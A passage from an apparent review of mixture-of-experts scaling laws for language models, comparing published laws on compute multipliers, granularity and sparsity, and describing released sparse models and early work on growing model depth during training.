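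If the gain from adding experts saturates, a developer can't compensate for a weak slope by adding more experts, and no mixture-of-experts model can do better than a dense model of the vanishing size.

The law also gives compute multipliers. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a mixture-of-experts model that matches a dense model three times its active size saves a factor of three in FLOPs. For S-BASE with 128 experts, the fitted law gives a factor of 8.2 for the smallest model in the experiment, 3.5 at 1.3 billion active parameters and 1.5 at 100 billion. These factors depend on the test text. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the validation data, 284 million on LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word) and 535 million on the Pile (a large mixed collection of text).

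The vanishing point is very sensitive to small changes in the fitted coefficients, because it is calculated by dividing one small coefficient by another and raising 10 to the result. For RL-R, the coefficients rounded to three decimals give 32 billion parameters instead of the published 85 billion, and for hash routing they give about 215 billion instead of 83 billion. A straight line through the two S-BASE slopes in the table reaches zero near 250 billion, not 937 billion, which is 720 times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

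Clark and colleagues warn in an appendix that an error in the second decimal place of b would move the vanishing point by orders of magnitude. They also describe a larger test, of an RL-R model with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. If b had differed by just 0.01, RL-R's vanishing point would have been 9 billion parameters, and this model would have had almost no advantage. But it clearly beat a dense model of the same size after training on 100 billion tokens. Although the result could not be included in the fit because the training settings differed from those of the main experiment, it made an early fade unlikely.

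### What the fixed training length concealed

Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, so larger models had less data for their size. The smallest model saw about 7,900 tokens per active parameter and the largest about 100. At the vanishing point of 937 billion parameters, the figure would be 0.14. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended about 20, and no sensible developer would train a model that large on so little data. Because model size and relative training length changed together throughout the experiment, no formula fitted to its results could separate their effects.

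By the standard of 20 tokens per parameter, even the largest dense model in the experiment had plenty of data, but many of the experts didn't. With 512 experts and one expert per token, each expert receives about 250 million tokens on average. An expert in the smallest model has 2.1 million parameters, so it gets about 120 tokens per parameter. An expert in the largest has 34 million and gets fewer than 8 tokens per parameter. One would expect the benefit from extra experts to shrink under these conditions, whether or not it shrinks in models with enough data.

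The experiments with all three routing methods shared this flaw. Finding a positive c for each method was therefore weaker evidence of a general law than it seemed, because repeating an experiment with a different router can't reveal a problem with the training length.

Clark and colleagues state that the vanishing points depend heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with longer training. In an appendix, they report a small test with hash routing. They retrained the 15-million-parameter model with different numbers of experts and up to four times the data. The extra data lowered the loss by 0.05 nats without experts and by 0.07 nats with 512 experts. The difference is in the direction they expected, but at 0.02 nats it is only as large as the smallest gap they treated as meaningful. They also tested only the smallest model, where data was least scarce.

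Another weakness is that the law has no term for irreducible loss, yet it measures the benefit of experts as a percentage of the total loss. As models improve, irreducible loss makes up more of the total, so the same percentage cut in reducible loss looks smaller. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, the reducible share of the loss at 130 billion tokens falls from 48 percent for a model the size of Clark and colleagues' smallest to 22 percent for one the size of their largest. An architecture that always removed the same fraction of the reducible loss would therefore seem to lose more than half its benefit. By comparison, the S-BASE slope fell by slightly less than half.

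This comparison is rough, because the two sets of models differ and Clark and colleagues' dense models followed a pure power law fairly closely. The floor also can't explain the whole decline, since the S-BASE multiplier already falls from 8.2 to 5.5 between 15 million and 130 million active parameters, where the equivalent dense models are within the tested range. The benefit did shrink in this experiment, but the forecast that it would fall to zero depended on a formula in which it could only keep shrinking.

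### How a qualified forecast became received wisdom

The paper itself recommends routing for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters and concludes that the benefit should last beyond 900 billion. In the slides for its 2022 conference talk, also titled *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, the team attributes the diminishing returns to the training setup and adds that this "isn't some fundamental limitation of routing".

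Still, the idea of a fading benefit spread, partly because it agreed with earlier results. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) had found that experts cut the compute needed by a factor of about four at modest budgets and by less at larger ones. Their largest model, with 1.1 trillion total parameters, still beat a dense model trained with the same compute. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Clark and colleagues might have underestimated the gains because they trained on a fixed number of tokens. Yet the same paper said that the benefits of routing seem to diminish for very large models. Several of Hoffmann's team had also worked on the routing paper, and their main result, that data should grow with model size, was the best reason to doubt that paper's forecast.

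### The 2024 law

Krajewski and colleagues set out to remove the restrictions of a fixed training length and a fixed expert size. They ran over 100 experiments on mixture-of-experts models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They varied granularity from 1 to 16 and set the expansion rate to 64, following Clark and colleagues' recommendations. At this expansion rate, a model uses about one parameter in 43 for each token, so their largest model had 85 million active parameters, one-fifteenth as many as Clark and colleagues' largest.

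Their law extends the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + (a + g/G^δ)/N^α + b/D^β.

G is granularity, and N now counts total parameters, excluding the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. Finer experts reduce the size penalty. The data penalty doesn't depend on G, because longer training helped about equally at every granularity. Without the constant a, the size penalty would disappear as the experts became infinitely fine, implying that a small model could predict perfectly given enough data.

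| Fitted value | Mixture-of-experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Size coefficient, a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| Data coefficient, b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| Granularity coefficient, g | 2.1 | – |
| Granularity exponent, δ | 0.58 | – |
| Floor, E | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Raising granularity from 1 to 16 lowers the size penalty by about 8 percent. Krajewski and colleagues then searched for the model size, training length and granularity that give the lowest loss at each compute budget, counting the router's own FLOPs. The best granularity rose from 8 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 16 at 2 × 10^20 and 64 at 6 × 10^24. Based on these optima, they claimed that using experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOPs and by more than 40 beyond 10^25.

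### Why the conclusion flipped

According to Krajewski and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models need longer training before their advantage over dense models shows. If the training length stays fixed while the models grow, both kinds end up badly undertrained, and the dense model eventually performs better. The dense model never overtakes the mixture-of-experts model if the training data grows with model size.

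*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) provides direct evidence for the first part of this. It compares dense and mixture-of-experts models with only 10 or 20 million active parameters. The dense models did better at the training length that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, about 400 million tokens for the larger size. The mixture-of-experts models did better with five times more data at 20 million active parameters, and with twenty times more at 10 million. The active size stayed the same in each comparison, so the longer training alone reversed the result.

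A compute-optimal mixture-of-experts model also needs more data than a dense model with the same compute budget. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, fitted the best split of compute between model size and training data for each type. At 10^20 FLOPs, their formulas give about 34 billion tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and 22 billion for the dense one. They conclude that Clark and colleagues' use of a fixed dataset probably left the mixture-of-experts models undertrained relative to the dense ones, which made the comparison unfair.

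Krajewski and colleagues' law does not reproduce the reversal they describe. By their coefficients, the data penalty is smaller with experts than without from about 1,300 tokens onwards, which is almost no training. At Clark and colleagues' 130 billion tokens, it is 0.72 nats with experts and 1.04 without. Large dense models have a slightly smaller size penalty than models with the same number of active parameters and standard-size experts, but the difference never exceeds about 0.05 nats. So even with the training length fixed at 130 billion tokens, the law predicts lower loss with experts at every model size. The two forecasts therefore disagree partly because their formulas differ, and not only because one study varied the training length. Undertraining is still a good explanation for the mistaken 2022 forecast, but the evidence for it comes from the other experiments.

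Expert size was the second restriction. Clark and colleagues had tried sending each token to two or four experts and changing how many layers had experts. A single formula based on FLOPs and total parameters covered almost all of these variants, and they concluded that such details hardly affect scaling. But every expert was as wide as the layer it replaced, so using more of them per token took more compute. Krajewski and colleagues varied the granularity instead, which leaves the compute for the experts unchanged. By their law, the multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs is about 11 with standard-size experts and about 22 with a granularity of 16.

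### How well the second forecast holds up

The claim that the saving doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOPs can be checked against the fitted coefficients. If granularity stays fixed, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is

0.115 × 0.147 / 0.262 = 0.0645 with experts, and

0.126 × 0.127 / 0.253 = 0.0632 without.

The first exponent is only 2 percent higher. Here the budget is the new architecture's, so the multiplier grows as the budget raised to the power γ'/γ - 1, or about 0.02. Increasing the budget by five orders of magnitude raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.26, which would turn a 20-fold saving into a 25-fold one. Doubling the multiplier over the same range would need an exponent about 6 percent higher.

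The rest has to come from granularity and the router. The table shows the multipliers that follow from the published coefficients.

| Case | At 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^25 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-size experts | 11 | 14 |
| Best granularity for each budget | 22 | 32 |
| Published claim | 20 | over 40 |

The exponents account for a factor of 1.26 in the growth from 22 to 32, the rise in granularity from 16 to 64 for about 1.12, and the router, which uses a smaller share of the compute in larger models, for another 1.04. The coefficients are rounded, and small changes to the exponents could raise the 32 to 40, but they would also raise the 22. Most of the claimed saving comes from a better constant and is already present at 10^20 FLOPs. The growth from granularity relies on values of 32 and 64, which are outside the range used for the fit.

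The length of the extrapolation is a bigger problem. The largest run trained 49 million active parameters on 66 billion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, with N as active parameters. A budget of 10^25 is about 500,000 times larger. Even the figure for 10^20 is a projection to five times the compute of the largest run. The dense side of the comparison is extrapolated further. A 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOPs means matching a dense model trained with 2 × 10^21, which is 100 times more than any dense model in the study used. At 10^25, the dense equivalent would need 4 × 10^26, about 20 million times more than any dense model in the study. Clark and colleagues had extrapolated by a factor of 720, from runs that used up to 50 times more compute than the largest run here.

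The runs were also far from the compute-optimal settings they were used to predict. Under the law, a model with 100 million active parameters should be trained on about 4.4 billion tokens. The models used for the main fit all had fewer active parameters than that, yet were trained on at least 16 billion tokens. The forecast therefore extrapolates from small models trained on a lot of data to large models trained on much less data for their size.

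To test how stable their fit was, Krajewski and colleagues removed the 20 percent of models with the lowest loss and fitted the law again. They found the coefficients almost unchanged, but α fell to 0.114 and β to 0.140, which gives a compute exponent of 0.0628. That is slightly below the dense model's 0.0632, so these exponents would make the gap narrow with scale instead of widening. The comparison isn't perfect, since the dense figure comes from the full data, but it shows that an advantage of 2 percent is too small for this experiment to establish.

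Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the law to a smaller set of models with an expansion rate of 16, and got a compute exponent of 0.0715, 13 percent above the dense value. If both fits were right, models with an expansion rate of 16 would eventually overtake those with 64, even though extra experts normally lower the loss. More likely, the exponents are uncertain by several percent or more. They describe these results as preliminary.

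The assumed floor of 0.47 nats adds to the uncertainty. It is far below any loss they measured; the law gives a loss of nearly 2.9 for their best runs. For the largest model in the forecast, with a trillion active parameters, the law predicts a loss of 1.37, well below the floor of 1.82 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the text and tokenizer were different, but such a large gap is a reason to suspect the true floor is higher than 0.47. A higher floor would change the exponents of both types of model.

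Finally, every run used the same peak learning rate and batch size. Tian and colleagues tuned both for each compute budget, and they give this tuning as one reason their multipliers were usually below ten. They also point out that Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32, which would raise the multiplier regardless of tuning.

*OLMoE* (2024) reports an even smaller saving of about three times in FLOPs at 1.3 billion active parameters, and only about two times in training time.

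## How much more experts and sparser models gain: experiments since 2025

Experiments since 2025 confirm that mixture-of-experts models save compute compared with dense models at every budget tested, but by much less than the factor of 20 projected in 2024. At 10^20 FLOPs, the new estimates of the saving range from a factor of about 2 to about 5. The estimates differ more on how fast the saving grows with the budget, which determines how much compute experts save in the largest runs.

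### The saving over a dense model

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a single formula to dense models and to models with 2 to 32 experts. They ran over 280 experiments, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Every expert was as wide as the layer it replaced, and each token went to one expert. For any given number of experts the formula is that of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N as active parameters. The size and data coefficients, a and b, follow power laws in the number of experts, and the exponents α and β shift with its logarithm:

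α = 0.189 - 0.0098 ln K̂ and β = 0.178 + 0.0259 ln K̂,

where K̂ is the number of experts, adjusted for saturation as in Clark and colleagues' law. The floor E is the same for all models. The table gives the fitted exponents and the compute multipliers over a dense model that follow from the coefficients, with budgets counted for the mixture-of-experts model.

| Experts | Size exponent, α | Data exponent, β | Compute exponent | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^22 |
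|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.0944 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.0976 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.162 | 0.249 | 0.0981 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.0981 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Ludziejewski and colleagues express the gain as a percentage of FLOPs saved. A 60 percent saving corresponds to a multiplier of 2.5, and the 2.9 in the table corresponds to a 65 percent saving.

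With more experts, the loss falls more slowly as the model grows and faster as the data grows. Experts are therefore worth adding only if training is long enough. By this law, a model with 32 experts and one billion active parameters matches a dense model of 1.5 billion parameters after training on 2 billion tokens, one of 2.9 billion after 20 billion tokens and one of 3.2 billion after 100 billion. The model gains most of the benefit by about 20 tokens per active parameter.

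The two effects nearly cancel in the compute exponent. With 32 experts, the exponent is only 3.9 percent higher than for a dense model, so the multiplier grows by about 9 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 16 to 32 experts improves the constant but doesn't change the exponent.

The fit looks accurate. Ludziejewski and colleagues left the 30 runs with the lowest loss out of the fitting, and the largest error on those runs was 0.018. But they also used those runs to choose among candidate fits, so the test isn't fully independent. The biggest 32-expert run used only 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, so even the 10^20 figure for 32 experts is a projection.

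Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, modelled the multiplier directly and called it efficiency leverage. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. Most of the comparisons used budgets of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. They started from a design that uses 2 of 64 experts plus a shared expert that every token passes through, and changed one feature at a time. Their law is

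M = Â^(1.23 - 0.0761 log C + 0.0167 (log G)² - 0.117 log G), with Â ≈ A + 0.0163.

A is the share of experts that a token uses, counting the shared one, and G measures granularity. Using base 10 for the logarithm of C and base 2 for that of G reproduces the paper's predictions. Since Â is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger multiplier. With 3.1 percent of the experts in use and G = 12, the law gives a multiplier of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and 7.2 at 10^22.

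Here the multiplier grows by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, which means the compute exponent is about 10 percent higher than the dense model's. If that rate held, this design would reach a tenfold saving at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, well within the range of current training runs.

Tian and colleagues tested the law on a larger pair of models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about 7.2 times the compute. The final losses differed by less than 0.01 nats. By Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, 0.01 nats corresponds to a difference of about 16 percent in model size at that point, so the result fits any compute multiplier from about 6 to 8.

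The Ling-mini-beta run is better evidence than a projection because it used about 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, 17 times the largest budget in the main experiments. The law predicts a multiplier of 6.5 for that run, compared with 4.9 if the multiplier had stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The result therefore supports continued growth, though it rests on one pair of runs. Both models were also trained on far more data than is compute-optimal, with 164 tokens per parameter for the dense model and nearly 1,200 per active parameter for the mixture-of-experts model. Either type of model could have reached the same loss with less compute if its size and training data had been better balanced.

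### Why the estimates differ

The next table puts the laws side by side. The 2024 law is included for comparison.

| Law and design | At 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^22 | At 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 experts | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Tian and colleagues, 3.1% of experts used, coarse (G = 2) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Tian and colleagues, 3.1% of experts used, fine (G = 12) | 4.6 | 7.2 | 15 |
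| Krajewski and colleagues (2024), standard-size experts | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| Krajewski and colleagues (2024), best granularity | 22 | 26 | 32 |

Nobody has run a controlled comparison with dense models near 10^25 FLOPs. Even Ling-mini-beta used 2,000 times less compute than that, so the last column mostly shows how much small differences in slope matter.

Expert size explains much of the gap between the two 2025 laws. Ludziejewski and colleagues' design uses one expert out of 32, or 3.1 percent, the same share as Tian and colleagues' design, but its experts are three times as wide as even the coarse ones in the table. Extending Tian and colleagues' formula to experts that wide gives 1.9 at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.1 at 10^22, below the other law's 2.9 and 3.4.

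The training settings matter too. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best peak learning rate falls as the fourth root of the number of experts, so a model with 32 experts needs a rate 58 percent lower than a dense model of the same active size. When they left the number of experts out of their rule for the learning rate, the rule gave clearly worse rates for 32 experts. One reason, given in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), is that each expert learns from only its share of the tokens in a batch, while attention and the router learn from all of them. Settings tuned at one level of sparsity may therefore fail at another. It's hard to tell whether the uniform settings of the 2024 experiments favoured sparser or denser models.

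The two papers also count FLOPs differently. Ludziejewski and colleagues include the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. These make up 51 million of the 79 million active parameters in their smallest model, but only 9 percent in their largest. Experts can't reduce the compute spent on these parameters, so including them lowers the multiplier most in small models. This alone may explain some of the multiplier's growth with model size. Tian and colleagues leave embeddings out and count the part of attention that grows with text length.

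The laws also have different floors for the loss. Ludziejewski and colleagues put the floor at 1.36 nats, the 2024 law has it at 0.47, and Tian and colleagues fit plain power laws with no floor. These choices hardly matter within the range of the data, but they could change the multiplier a great deal at 10^25 FLOPs.

All the figures in the table let total parameters grow freely. A limit on memory changes the answer, but two studies disagree about how. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that there is a best level of sparsity for a fixed number of total parameters, and that it rises with the training budget. The best number of experts falls as the budget grows under Ludziejewski and colleagues' law. For a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, it is 16 at 10^22 FLOPs, 8 at 10^23 and 1, a dense model, at 10^24. Abnar and colleagues explain that too much sparsity hurts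 a model that is small for its budget. That explanation fits the fall in the number of experts better than the rise in sparsity they found, because a model of fixed size becomes smaller relative to its budget as the budget grows.

### Whether the gains level off

Without a limit on total parameters, adding experts has helped as far as anyone has tested. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple and MIT, define sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use. They trained models at five budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs, fitted the loss as a function of size and sparsity, and looked for its lowest point. At every budget, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose to about 98 percent, the highest they tried. The best models had more total parameters, fewer active ones and more training tokens.

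They also saw no significant difference between budgets in how steeply the loss fell with sparsity. That is mild evidence for a growing multiplier, because the same reduction in loss is worth more compute at a larger budget. Their general formula adds two terms to that of Hoffmann and colleagues:

c/(1 - S)^λ + d/((1 - S)^δ N^γ).

N is total parameters here, and γ is just another fitted exponent. The second term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size.

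Adding experts can keep lowering the loss while bringing diminishing returns, so it helps to measure the gain from each doubling. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a scaling law for sparsity, the total number of experts divided by the number active, based on the developers' small-scale runs. The developers kept 8 experts active, varied the total, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.5. A sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than 16, and 1.15 times less than 32. The table shows the gain from each step in sparsity, alongside the gains implied by the other two laws at 10^20 FLOPs.

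| Experts per expert used | *Kimi K2* | Ludziejewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues (G = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| 32 to 48 | 1.15 | – | – |
| 32 to 64 | – | – | 1.22 |
| 64 to 128 | – | – | 1.15 |

The Kimi figures show no levelling off. The step from 32 to 48 is a little over half a doubling, and at the same rate a full doubling would give a factor of 1.27. Tian and colleagues' law does level off, because it adds a constant, 0.0163, to the share of experts in use. By that law, a design that now uses 3.1 percent of its experts could gain at most another factor of 1.7 at 10^20 FLOPs, or 2.0 at 10^22, even with infinitely many experts. This ceiling comes from the formula and not from the experiments, in which the sparsest models, using 0.8 percent of their experts, had the lowest loss at every budget.

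Neither picture offers another tenfold gain from more experts alone. At the steady rate in the Kimi figures, a tenfold gain would take twelve or thirteen more doublings, from the 384 experts in Kimi K2 to roughly two million. Experimental designs of that kind exist. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called PEER, which picks a few experts from over a million tiny ones. But the survey also notes that scoring experts, loading their weights and moving data between chips all take more work as the number of experts grows.

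### How finely to divide the experts

Tian and colleagues found that the best granularity stayed fixed as compute increased, whereas in the 2024 law it rose. They defined granularity, G, as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, and varied it from 2 to 16 while holding the FLOPs per token and the share of experts in use constant. At each budget from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, the loss fell as G increased to about 12, then rose. A G of 12 corresponds to a granularity of about 24 on the 2024 scale.

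Moving from G = 2 to the optimum raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.38, at any budget. The multiplier changes by only about 1 percent between G = 8 and G = 16, so a developer who picks any value in that range gets nearly all of the gain. Coarser experts did better when the router spread tokens unevenly among the experts, which suggests that a better router could make use of finer ones, and the optimum might then move.

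The largest controlled test of granularity is *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, a study by Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA. They compared models with 8 full-size experts to models with 64 experts an eighth as wide, matching active and total parameters. They had no dense baseline, so the savings they found are in addition to those from using experts at all.

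Among models with 11 billion total parameters, those using eight small experts per token needed fewer training steps to match those using one full-size expert. The saving was 21.6 percent in runs of 25 billion tokens, 27.9 percent at 50 billion and 33.6 percent at 100 billion, equivalent to multipliers of 1.28, 1.39 and 1.51. These figures probably understate the saving slightly, because they compare the full-size-expert model at the end of its run with the small-expert model partway through its own, before its learning rate had fallen to its final value.

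Saving steps saves compute only if each step uses the same amount of compute. Using two full-size experts per token also saved about a third of the steps, but raised the active parameters from 2.7 to 3.9 billion. In total, that version needed about as many FLOPs as the one-expert model.

At 56 billion total parameters and 300 billion tokens, finer experts lowered the loss from 1.811 to 1.779 in the one-expert design and from 1.780 to 1.757 in the two-expert design. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose by 1.7 points in both. These runs took 2 to 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, far more than any others in this literature. They also allow a multiplier to be measured directly. The fine-grained model with 10.7 billion active parameters matched the coarse one with 17.1 billion, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. Krajewski and colleagues' 2024 law implies about 1.9 for a granularity of 8, though for models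 with many more experts. So this part of the law was roughly right, and the gain from finer experts persisted when scale increased about a thousandfold.

Finer experts also seem to matter more in sparser models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a joint law to granularities from 1 to 8 and finds that the difference in loss between the coarsest and finest experts grows as sparsity rises. The difference shrinks as models get larger if sparsity is held fixed.

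### The rest of the architecture

Two studies from 2026 looked for gains in how the rest of the model fits around the experts. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained over 670 models at six compute budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Fully describing such a model takes 16 numbers, far too many to search together. They fixed some by convention, including 8 active experts out of 288, and derived others from the budget. That left FLOPs per token, active parameters, total parameters and the width of the model. Changing the width hardly altered how settings of the other three ranked, so they could search for those three first and the width afterwards.

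At every budget, the loss barely changed when total parameters were between 18 and 25 times the active ones. This range doesn't identify an optimal sparsity because, with the number of experts fixed, the ratio depends on how much of the model consists of experts rather than attention and ordinary layers.

Wan and colleagues also found that the range of widths giving a loss within 0.1 percent of the best widens at larger budgets. They conclude that large models tolerate deviations from the ideal shape, so engineers can choose dimensions that suit the hardware. Part of the widening may occur because the threshold is a fixed percentage of the loss. By Besiroglu and colleagues' law, 0.1 percent of the loss corresponds to about 1.2 percent of compute at 10^18 FLOPs and 2.3 percent at 3 × 10^20, so the same threshold allows a larger share of compute to be wasted at the larger budget. Either way,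 perfecting the width of a model already in this range would save only a few percent of compute.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, asked how to divide the FLOPs for each token between experts and attention. The best ratio r of expert to attention compute rose with the budget as a power law:

r = 6.7 × 10^-5 (1 - S)^(-1.23) · C^p, with p = 0.24 (1 - S)^0.21.

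With 95 percent of experts unused (S = 0.95), the formula gives a ratio of about 1.0 at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.7 at 10^22. With 87.5 percent unused, it gives 1.1 and 2.2. Larger models should therefore devote relatively more to experts, but this shift should be slower in sparser models.

Li and colleagues then built the ratio into a law for the loss, and report that it predicted results at a sparsity they had left out of the fit. But their printed coefficients include a minimum loss of 13.7 nats, which is worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. At least one of the coefficients must be wrong, so the printed law can't show how much compute a better ratio saves. The saving is probably small, because Tian and colleagues saw little effect on the loss when they varied attention's share of the FLOPs between 20 and 50 percent, which corresponds to ratios from 4 down to 1. Replacing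 the first few expert layers with dense ones also made little difference in their experiments.

### Equal loss, different skills

Calculating a compute multiplier from loss assumes that two models with the same loss are equally useful. This assumption held for most of the tasks Abnar and colleagues tested. Sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks need more computation per token, and a sparse model uses less per token than a dense model with the same loss.

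They cite an earlier result that points the same way. Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding experts kept improving memorization, while performance on reasoning tasks levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total number of parameters. That is a hard standard for a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Ling-mini-beta and its dense rival allow a comparison at nearly equal loss and larger scale. The sparse model's average over all benchmarks was slightly higher, 45.5 against 44.0, but the results on reasoning were mixed:

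| Benchmark | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval (multi-step logic) | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 65.0 | 67.6 |

The sparse model scored much lower on BBH, but it did better on multi-step logic, competition mathematics and reading comprehension, where Abnar and colleagues had found the weakness. These results don't fit a general deficit in reasoning. Sparse models may do worse on particular tasks, but nobody has shown which property of a task determines whether they do.

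Any deficit may also matter less now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds computation without adding parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models gained more from such reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. If that holds for large models, a sparse model could make up the deficit when it is used, but its answers would be longer.

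### Sparsity in released models

Developers have moved a long way towards sparser designs, as the table shows. Most of its figures come from their own reports.

| Model | Year | Experts used per token | Share of experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2023 | 2 of 8 | 25% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
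| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 4 of 128 | 3.1% | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | – | – | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

The big increase in sparsity came before 2025. Since DeepSeek-V3, the share of experts in use has continued to fall slowly, while the share of active parameters has shown no clear trend. Kimi K3 uses a smaller fraction of its experts than Kimi K2 but a larger fraction of its parameters.

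Kimi K2 largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3 but has 384 experts instead of 256, partly because of Moonshot AI's scaling law. The developers also tested a sparsity of 64 but settled on 48 because sparser models complicate the infrastructure. Doubling the number of attention heads would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but they decided against it because it would also have raised the FLOPs for using the model on long texts by 83 percent.

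Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues' scaling law predicts that a dense model would have needed about 15 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Nobody has trained that dense model, and the law's prediction that the saving grows with compute has been tested only once, at 5 × 10^21 FLOPs. Whatever the true saving, current models already benefit from it, so a new architecture has to improve on models like Kimi K2.

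Sparsity itself accounts for little of the gain in the next model in the series. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the new model scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than Kimi K2, but its sparsity rose only from 48 to 56, which is worth about 5 percent by the earlier Kimi figures. The rest must come from the other changes, which include a new kind of attention, new connections between layers, a redesigned expert layer, and better data and training. The abstract gives only one figure for all the changes together. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the redesigned layer compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts, which reduces traffic and made 896 experts feasible.

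The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a later release, is less sparse than Kimi K2. It has about a third as many total parameters and uses twice the share of them for each token. It ranks first or second among open models on most tests of coding and agent work, although all but one of the models it was compared with have more active parameters. Its main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning. Differences in data and training could explain both the strong and the weak results, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of sparsity, but they do show that a model can compete without being among the sparsest.

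## Experiments on depth, looping and alternatives to attention

Designers can also change how many layers each token passes through and how tokens exchange information. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published an experiment on depth that is the most direct test so far of whether an architecture can improve a language model's scaling exponent. The main potential benefit of alternatives to attention is more efficient processing of long texts, although some also seem to learn more from each token.

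### Growing a model during training

Every model in the experiment has three parts. The prelude, a stack of ordinary transformer blocks, turns the input into a representation e. The core, another stack, updates a running state h and can run several times in a row. The coda turns the final state into a prediction. In an ordinary transformer, the core runs once and the state passes from part to part unchanged. The other designs apply a boundary operator before each pass through the core and again before the coda:

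BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe.

Norm rescales the state to a standard size, and α is a fixed weight. In deep transformers, each block adds its output to the state, so the state grows and later blocks change it by smaller and smaller fractions. The operator addresses this known weakness by rescaling the state, which restores the full influence of each pass. Adding e keeps the original input available.

A core that runs twice can use the same weights both times, forming a loop, or separate weights for each pass. Chen and colleagues call these versions tied and untied. Both use the same number of FLOPs, but the untied model stores more parameters. Some models also grow during training, switching from two passes to four after half to four-fifths of the run. A tied model then runs its core more often, while an untied model gets copies of the trained core, which go on to learn separately. The idea is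 that networks learn simple patterns first, so a model that is deep from the start devotes compute to layers it can't use yet.

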